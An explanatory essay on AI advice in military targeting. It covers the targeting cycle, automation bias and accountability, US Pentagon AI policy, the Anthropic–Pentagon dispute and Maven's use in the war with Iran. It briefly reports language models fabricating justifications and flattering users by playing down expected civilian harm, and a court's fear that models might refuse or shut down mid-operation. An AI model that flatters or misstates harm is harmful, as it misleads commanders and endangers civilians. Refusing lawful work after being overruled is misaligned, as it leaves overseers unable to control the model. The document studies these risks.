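# AI advice to military and security decision makers, and where human accountability must remain

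## What AI advice is and how it enters a decision to use force

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognising objects, forecasting events or writing text, usually using patterns found in large amounts of data. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, find possible targets, compare plans and estimate the harm an attack would do. In most of these uses, a person still makes the formal decision. AI advice is what the software shows that person beforehand, such as a label on an image, a summary, a ranked list or a recommended weapon.

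AI has two roles in security policy. It is a subject of government decisions, as when a defence ministry chooses whether to adopt a system, which company to buy it from and which tasks to bar it from. It also supplies advice to people who are deciding other things, such as whether a building is an arms depot, which of two plans would lead to fewer deaths, or in principle even whether to go to war. Different people usually make these two kinds of decision, often years apart, but what a ministry buys affects the advice its staff later receive. If it accepts software that displays a score without the images behind it, an analyst with four minutes to check a target has nothing to check the score against. The roles can also coincide, as when an official asks a chatbot to compare bids for a new AI system.

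### A definition and its neighbours

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to give a person information, predictions or recommendations, and leaves the decision to that person. Typical inputs are satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, according to the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe. One system might label a vehicle as armoured. Another might report 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommend long-range artillery. An analyst can compare the label with the picture, but the recommendation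 combines an identification, a forecast and a choice of weapon, each of which needs its own check.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC (2022), its sensors register something that fits a generalised "target profile", and the match triggers a strike. The same recognition software could be used in an advice tool, where a match would send a message to a person instead.

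Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, and much of it follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an officer can trace why. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, instead derives rules from examples. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, explains that a machine learning system may give different outputs for similar inputs, and that its users may not be able to tell why.

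A human staff officer also summarises, ranks and recommends, and can also be wrong, tired or eager to please. But a commander can ask the officer how she knows something, send her back to look again, and discipline her for carelessness. She also has legal duties of her own. Software has no such duties, and although it can generate an explanation of its advice, that explanation also needs checking.

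Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because it is common, but they warn that it presumes the exchange leaves the human better equipped, which is disputed.

### Hard cases

Suppose a system scores 400 buildings and shows an officer the ten highest. This is decision support by the definition above, since nothing happens until she approves. But the cut-off has already excluded the other 390 buildings without anyone looking at them. From the list alone, she cannot tell that the eleventh building would serve the same purpose with no one living nearby, or that all ten entries rest on one faulty sensor. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo, argue that such systems shape the set of choices before the human arrives. The officer still decides, but how much she controls the decision depends on whether she can open the full list and see what drove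 the ranking, and it is less than her signature suggests.

Chains of software raise a similar difficulty. Holland Michel imagines one system that identifies a threat, a second that plans a response and a third that picks the weapon, with a person at the end who can only accept or refuse the whole package. That person is a "human in the loop" because the system cannot act without someone's approval, but a person can be in the loop without being able to judge the package well. If the default were changed so that the attack went ahead unless somebody objected within thirty seconds, no further human action would be needed, and the arrangement would be an autonomous weapon with a supervisor.

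Some weapons can switch from human control to acting on their own in mid-flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ukrainian module that lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Lawyers and diplomats often use a more demanding standard than having a human in the loop. This standard, "meaningful human control", requires that people have the understanding, time and authority to shape or refuse an outcome, though its exact conditions remain in dispute.

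### Image recognition, data fusion and language models

Wood and colleagues want people to stop debating "AI" in general, because an objection to one type of system often does not hold for another. Three types matter most for advice on the use of force.

Developers train an image recognition program on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. Given a new picture, the program returns a label and usually a score, which reflects how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. A score of 0.9 for "rocket launcher" means a 90 per cent chance of a launcher only if testers have confirmed that the scores are accurate in these conditions, and it never means that an attack would be lawful. The program typically fails by making a false match or missing an object when snow, camouflage, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar civilian vehicle makes the picture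 differ from the training set. Wood and colleagues point to a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. At cinema speed, these would fill less than ten hours, although well-chosen stills can cover more variety than continuous film. A large number of images is therefore weak evidence of what a program has learned to handle.

Data fusion combines information from different sources. For example, radar picks up an unknown shape on a road, a camera covers the same spot, and the software joins the two into a single record of a truck. Fusion fails when it joins records that do not belong together, for instance because a phone has changed hands. It can also count one source twice, so that two reports based on the same intercepted call look like independent confirmation. A large fusion product also carries over the errors in all its sources. MetaConstellation,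 from the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media, and lets users ask questions in plain English.

That question box relies on the third type. A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue text plausibly, and can therefore summarise, translate, draft plans and answer questions. Its output can be fluent but wrong. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users readier to accept a bad recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of flattery. For example, a model might play down expected civilian harm because a true figure would complicate the mission. They base this on experiments with commercial models and call it plausible in military use, but do not report finding it there.

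All three types share two weaknesses. First, an enemy can plant false or harmful material in the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning, or can hide and mislead as armies always have. Second, forecasts are only as good as the regularities they rely on. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people. Predictions of what an enemy will do next lack both good models and direct data, and no amount of computing power will remove all of the uncertainty.

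### One target through the cycle

The targeting cycle runs from setting aims, through finding, checking and approving a target, to attacking it and assessing the result. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, describes the work as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The cycle has six phases, and a fictional grain depot outside the fictional town of Ostrel can pass through all of them.

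Rockets have been hitting a port, and the government wants them stopped. The first phase begins before anyone has mentioned a depot as a target. Political leaders approve the rules of engagement, which state when the military may use force, and the categories of target it may attack. The commander turns the political aim into the objective of ending the rocket fire within two weeks. AI may summarize earlier reports or simulate how the enemy would react. The commander also decides where, when and for what tasks the staff may rely on such tools.

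AI advice appears in the second phase, which the U.S. Department of Defense calls target development and prioritization. An image-recognition program flags long vehicles beside the depot. A fusion tool links them to the radar track of a recent launch and to a phone active at both places. A language model summarizes sixty reports in one page. The analyst opens the original image, reads the most important reports, and looks for contrary evidence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes a target's physical features from its function, which observers often cannot see directly and may have to speculate about. Here the long vehicles are a physical feature, but the depot's function as a rocket store is an inference that a person must take responsibility for.

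Software then ranks the depot fourth on a list, with a confidence level, its sources and a first estimate of civilian harm. Officers decide whether it belongs on the list. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a target's importance depends on what it lets the enemy do. A place on the list also does not make an attack lawful. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions.

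In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target. Software can model the blast, propose a bomb and a direction of approach, and estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. Staff enter the weapon, the type of target, and the number and distance of civilians, and receive a score. In many armed forces, a more senior commander must make the decision if the score exceeds a set threshold. The score's accuracy depends on the entries, and traditional tools cannot always account for passers-by. The score also doesn't measure the military advantage of destroying the depot. A person must assess that advantage, because proportionality depends on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to it.

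The commander approves the attack in the fourth phase, with a legal adviser's assessment to hand, and assigns aircraft, perhaps from a software-optimised schedule. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) calls the fifth phase "mission planning and force execution". At dawn a new image suggests that the vehicles are about to leave. Staff had handled the depot as deliberate targeting, which allows time to plan, but it now becomes dynamic targeting, which deals with late discoveries and changes. An analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system returns one, shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and raises the estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways build their own illustration around a similar moment, in which the officers and the lawyer must weigh the target's escape against added danger to people nearby. The software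 has worked well in this version, but the officers and the lawyer have minutes to decide and must still be ready to call off the attack if a bus pulls up.

The cycle ends with assessment. A program compares images from before and after the strike. People establish whether launchers were there and whether civilians died, then decide whether to strike again or open an investigation. Their answers may become training data. If hurried staff record every destroyed building as a confirmed rocket site, the next version of the software will learn from misidentified buildings as though they had been identified correctly.

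### What advocates expect, and what could go wrong

The first argument for AI advice is that militaries have more information to review than people can handle. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019. The Pentagon's Maven programme was meant to process this backlog, which would take one analyst over 450 years to watch without sleeping. Air-defence crews face a smaller version of the problem because they cannot scan the whole sky by eye.

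AI can also speed up military planning. The ICRC study reports estimates that target searches could shrink from hours to minutes, and cites an experiment in which a planning aid cut 16 hours of staff work to 20 minutes. Software does not get tired, and it applies the same procedure to every image. It may also find the one report among thousands that shows a school next to the target.

This last point matters legally because attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC has warned about military AI for years, but it accepts that careful use could help forces comply with the law and reduce civilian harm. It suggests tools that track where civilians are, recognise protective emblems or help choose a less destructive weapon. The fair comparison is between AI advice and the judgment of exhausted staff watching too many screens, so refusing the software could also lead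 to deaths.

Much of this is still expected rather than demonstrated. Holland Michel, who worked from interviews and published documents, writes of "perceived" benefits. A faster plan is not necessarily a better one, and much depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. Using that time to check the depot again protects people, but using it to consider forty more depots gives each one no more scrutiny than before. US Army guidance already treats "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

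The other worry is that people reading the advice may rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Commanders need calibrated reliance, which means following advice about as often as its accuracy warrants. Experiments can measure how far people fall short of this, but it is harder to achieve in war because nobody knows how accurate the advice is in a particular town in a particular week. Long dependence may also erode the skill an analyst needs to catch errors.

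### The people in the chain

Many people contributed to the strike on the depot, most of them far from the aircraft. A data keeper maintained the map and the register of protected sites. A developer chose the training examples and tested the program. A buyer in the ministry accepted the program's known limits. The commander set the rules for its use, the analyst vouched for the target, and an approving officer authorised the attack. Political leaders had decided which targets forces could attack and for what purpose. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Anyone who examines only the final approval will therefore miss most of the places where a decision can go wrong.

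Responsibility, accountability and legal liability are easily confused. A person or body is responsible for an act or omission when it can rightly be attributed to them, for praise or blame. Accountability is the duty to bear the consequences of a decision and to explain it to someone entitled to judge it. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to compensate under a particular body of law.

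Suppose a clinic had opened in the depot's west wing six weeks before the strike. The data keeper received the notice but never entered it. The approving officer followed every procedure, saw no clinic on the screen, and authorised an attack that killed patients. The data keeper is responsible for the omission, but the approving officer is accountable for the decision, which means she must explain it to an inquiry and may lose her post, although the error was not hers. Whether either is criminally liable depends on what the law requires them to have known or intended. The state might owe compensation even if a court convicts neither.

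Command responsibility would probably not supply the missing accountability. It makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew of or should have known of, and an honest mistake may not be a crime. Some philosophers also suspect that there can be a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine contributes to a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The missing clinic is not such a case, because somebody had received the notice. A better candidate would be a clinic that was on the map but that the software left out of its summary for reasons nobody could have foreseen, even though the system had passed every reasonable test.

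## What governments have decided about military AI

Before a military can use AI software, a government has to buy it and somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. A defence ministry chooses how fast to adopt AI, which suppliers to depend on, what conditions to accept from them, and which tasks to keep from AI altogether. It makes these choices while guessing at what its rivals can do. The United States has the fullest public record of such choices, partly because Congress holds hearings and companies can sue.

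### The American strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, and the Pentagon released it three days later as the AI Acceleration Strategy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained it to a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he said the military should use what commercial AI companies build rather than try to compete with them. His office had cut the time needed to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. It had also launched seven "pacesetting" projects, including a drone-swarm programme and a simulator for trying out tactics.

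The strategy also changed the Pentagon's terms for buying AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows.

GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million a day by June, Constantin reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). In May, Stanley counted over 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. About 30,000 people had received training, or roughly one user in forty. The platform began with Google's Gemini. By September the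 Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok and opening them to three million staff, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

The user totals are hard to interpret. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the largest figure, but *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) suggests that perhaps a quarter of them use it heavily. A clerk who reformats a memo and an officer who asks for a summary of intelligence reports each count as one user. Some of the agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, which Stanley presents as an improvement on static manuals. But lawyers can review a manual once for everybody, while an agent may word its answer differently for each person.

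Safeguards have not grown at the same pace. A 2024 presidential memorandum requires agencies to test national security AI for certain risks, but lets them waive its safeguards if these would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Brennan Center also reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

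President Trump told *Time* magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, but a remark to a magazine doesn't bind military targeting staff as an order would. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted the same assurance from Defence Secretary Hegseth. At a hearing that month, she complained that he had not ruled out letting AI make final targeting decisions, as Lee reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

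### The race argument

Hegseth told the same hearing, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." The reasoning is that rivals will adopt military AI and the faster side wins, so whoever delays loses. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham.

There is good evidence that rivals will adopt military AI, but less evidence about how well their systems work. Stanley cites estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, but says in the same testimony that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that adversaries can win only by controlling the production of AI. If so, China's advantage lies in power stations and data centres, and rushing to buy targeting software would not reduce it. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official whom Lee interviewed,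 thinks that the United States has better military AI but that Russia fields it sooner because it worries much less about killing civilians or its own troops, which suggests that early fielding can be a sign of low standards. Chinese planners can also read American strategies, and each purchase that Washington makes out of fear gives Beijing a reason to buy as well.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026), a research fellow at the National Defense University, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move faster than unaided people can follow, and that acting quickly brings more advantage than waiting for international norms. The argument is plainly right about shooting down missiles but less obviously right about choosing targets, where a quick mistake may kill civilians and leave the enemy's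 rockets untouched. The figures Stanley offers from the war with Iran as proof of success measure targets struck and time saved, not how many of the targets were correct. Annett wants armed forces to measure the quality of decisions as well. Annett also sees an advantage in fast AI's ability to "compress opportunities for political intervention" by an opponent. If both sides achieve this, both governments will have less time to stop a war that neither wants.

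Even if rivals are adopting AI and speed does help, it does not follow that every delay loses. Suppose a ministry could spend three more months testing a targeting tool. Let *q* be the chance that the tests find a serious defect that the ministry can fix, and *H* the harm the defect would have done. Let *p* be the chance that a rival exploits the delay, and *L* the resulting loss. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, waiting is worthwhile if

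*q* × *H* > *p* × *L*.

In an invented example, waiting has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 15 and a 2 per cent chance of leading to a loss of 100 to a rival. The expected benefit is 3 and the expected loss is 2, so the ministry should wait. If the rival's chance is really 4 per cent, the expected loss is 4 and the ministry should go ahead. Intelligence services can seldom estimate a rival's progress to within two percentage points, so an official who already wants to hurry can usually find an estimate that supports it. A ministry can learn more about *q* by testing its own software. It can also hurry with tools for leave schedules, where mistakes do little harm, and take longer over tools that nominate targets.

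Rushing a military system into use can also weaken the side that deploys it. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the drone maker Anduril was a "black box". The Army could not tell whether unauthorised users were accessing the system's applications and data. According to the Brennan Center, the Army has apparently dealt with the problem, but an enemy might have found it first. Competition with rivals is a good reason to invest in AI and to study what they are doing with it, but it does not justify skipping tests on a particular product, since a longer trial of one targeting tool would not amount to disarmament.

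### What other governments have published

China wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations weapons talks, Chinese diplomats urged states not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) called for rapid adoption and set out ethical principles, including human responsibility and reliability. NATO adopted six principles in 2021, among them lawfulness, accountability and "governability", which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of the Pentagon's Maven system.

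In all of these documents, governments seek the advantages of AI and promise that people will stay in charge, but none explains in much detail what a commander should do when a principle slows down an operation. Hegseth's strategy is more open about its priorities. The title of its section on "responsible AI" rejects "utopian idealism". In Europe, civilian law does not provide the missing guidance, because the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

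### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a US company, soon refused to accept the American policy on suppliers. It makes the language model Claude, which American intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's conditions for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Claude could still advise people about targets under these conditions, and the Pentagon was using it through Maven to analyse intelligence.

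In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

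Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. One of the statutes behind the label defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The formal determination is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified the determination, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

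Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court soon suspended the measures before it. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to do the same. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

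On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. According to the evidence, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

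Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the label under the other statute, by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and cited the danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's finding about deployed models doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic also trains their replacements. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. The seriousness of the danger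 depends largely on how good the tests are.

By September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. In October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key terms although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

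### Should a supplier limit what a military does?

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They disagree about companies that sell to the military but attach conditions.

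The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. AFPI's Joel Thayer objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If five suppliers each write their own rules, an officer also may not know which tool will be available for which task. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If that is accurate, the offer of flexibility did Anthropic's case more harm than the prohibitions did, because a commander can plan around a fixed rule, while granting exceptions by telephone would make the company part of the military's decision-making.

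But the maker of a system often knows best where it fails. Nobody would accuse a manufacturer of usurping command if it refused to certify a helicopter for flight in ice. Allowing "any lawful use" also assumes that the law is adequate, and Amodei argued that surveillance law was written before anyone could analyse personal data on this scale. Anthropic now argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

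Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits. It said that Claude could not yet do certain things safely, which testing can confirm or refute. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict the company's deeply held values. That is a good reason for Anthropic not to sell, but a weak basis for governing a military, because another company may hold different values or change its mind. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. One supplier's refusal therefore delays a use of AI more than it prevents it. A lasting limit would have to come from Congress, where some senators have proposed one.

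### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to set limits for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that people will keep control over any decision to use them. Their statements differ on whether people must also control the steps that inform the decision, which is where AI advice would come in. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed human control over the decision itself but did not mention the information behind it. Britain has also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for such use.

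None of these commitments keeps AI out of early warning. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports, with 90 per cent confidence, that missiles are on their way. An officer forwards the report, and a president with ten minutes to decide orders a launch. A human was involved at each step, so any of the four governments could say it had kept its commitment, even if the software had misclassified sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

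In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Modern commitments to human control of nuclear weapons would keep a person in Petrov's role, but they don't require that person to have a second, independent source of data or time to consult it. The omission may be deliberate, since AI might also help to recognise false alarms, and no nuclear power wants to publish how its warning system works. Human control is also an easy promise to make, because few leaders would want to hand over the decision to launch anyway. It would be harder for them to decide which information may come from software and who must check it.

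### What outsiders cannot see

Published strategies and contract announcements are evidence of what leaders want and what they have bought, but it is much harder to find out how analysts use the software. The Pentagon announced that its agreements with the seven companies would "augment warfighter decision-making", a phrase that could describe a tool for sorting reports or one for choosing targets. The rule that lets agencies waive their safeguards is public, but it does not show how often they do so. China's public papers are even less specific, and no Chinese company has sued the armed forces and forced the release of their emails.

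Suppliers may not know much more. Anthropic could not see the questions that Pentagon staff put to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its conditions. During its dispute over two forbidden uses, it had no direct way of checking whether either was taking place.

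## What records from recent wars show

American forces have used Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, in war since 2017. Outsiders cannot read the questions analysts put to it, but soldiers have described it to journalists, officials have given Congress figures about it, and casualty monitors have counted strikes and deaths in the wars where it was used. Similar records exist for Israel's war in Gaza and Ukraine's defence against Russia. Most of this evidence concerns speed, with much less on whether the targets were correct.

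### Maven from 2017 to the war with Iran

Maven began as a plan to have software watch drone video. A start-up was paid $120,000 to build a demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and the deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people. Special operations troops in Somalia received the first version at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Such a tool can still be useful if someone has time to discard the false detections.

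Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after its employees protested. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the program most users now see. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for choosing targets. The system spread through the armed services after 2022, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a "program of record", with a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget.

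*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. It puts them all on one map, including drone video, satellite and ground radar, and intercepted signals. Image recognition draws a yellow box around each possible target, and a user confirms or rejects the label. For a confirmed target, the system ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. That wasted a lot of time, though some of those handovers may have given a second person a reason to look at the target.

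The system gained a language model in late 2024, when Palantir connected it to Anthropic's Claude. Users could then question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could request a list of enemy missile batteries or senior commanders, for example, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Such a ranking depends on a judgement about the enemy's plans, which no single image can confirm.

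CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. It gives several figures to support the claim about speed but none for the claim about rigour. Part of its description of the system comes from unpublished Palantir documents and the company's own demonstrations.

### What the official figures measure

In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Iran within weeks. The White House had given the same total for the first 38 days. It listed more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up well under half of the total. It called every target legitimate, although a missile had hit a school in Minab on the first day.

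The total counts what American forces struck during a war in which they used Maven, without separating targets the software found from those planners already had on file. Planners file targets such as air-defence sites and factories years ahead. CSIS writes that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but does not explain how the earlier limit was measured.

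Counts of Maven users are similarly imprecise. Stanley counted over 50,000. CSIS estimated about 80,000 by starting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Either growth had slowed or Stanley and CSIS were counting different things. In 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

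Stanley also testified that Maven has compressed targeting "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East "from weeks to hours". Synchronising probably means agreeing which unit will strike what, and when. Stanley does not define "targeting" in the first claim, or say when either measurement starts and ends. If synchronising takes hours, the whole process cannot take seconds, so the faster figure must describe a smaller step, perhaps the time between choosing a target and receiving a list of available aircraft. Suppose software flags a truck in four seconds, a lawyer reviews the file for two hours and the aircraft needs forty minutes to arrive. An official could accurately report "seconds" or "hours" for the same strike, depending on which steps were counted.

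According to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the 20 were working in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that ran from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell faced a real enemy living among civilians. The brief also doesn't define "performance", because Probasco explains how the Army built the system and deliberately leaves out the details of its use. The omission is unfortunate because an exercise is one of the few settings where somebody knows the right answers and could count the mistakes.

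Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. But Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who until 2025 ran the agency responsible for Maven's image recognition, later presented that rate as something Maven could already do and said that the 20 people had exceeded the Iraq cell, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

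Figures on accuracy are scarcer and older. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. The current models are probably much better, but the Pentagon publicizes their speed and not their error rates.

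### How long a reviewer has

Suppose that people had to check all 1,000 of the first day's targets in Iran within that day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer who never slept would have 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers working twelve hours each would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target. In general,

*time per target* = *number of reviewers* × *time each one works* ÷ *number of targets*.

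| Reviewers | Hours each | Targets a day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 342 | 42 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |

The third row uses the average daily pace of the first 38 days in Iran. The last row assumes that language models make targeting five times faster, as an anonymous official told Manson they do, and that commanders use the whole gain for more targets. The staffing figures are invented. Planners had also probably chosen many of the first day's targets in advance. That would have allowed more time for each, but an early check could have been out of date by the morning of the attack.

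The software could be identical in all four rows. The rows differ in how many people the commander assigns and how many targets the commander wants. To attack 5,000 targets a day with the same care as 1,000, a headquarters would need 100 reviewers instead of 20. An army that presents Maven mainly as a way to save staff is unlikely to hire the additional 80.

The rules for reviewing targets matter as much as the number of reviewers and targets. If two people must check every target separately, each has 7.2 minutes per target instead of 14.4, but a mistake has to get past both. A commander could also let reviewers spend five minutes on each of 900 isolated radar sites, which would leave 99 minutes for each of the 100 targets in towns. The commander must also decide whether targets still unchecked when time runs out come off the list, which means a shortage of reviewers slows the war, or stay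 on it, which means civilians bear the risk.

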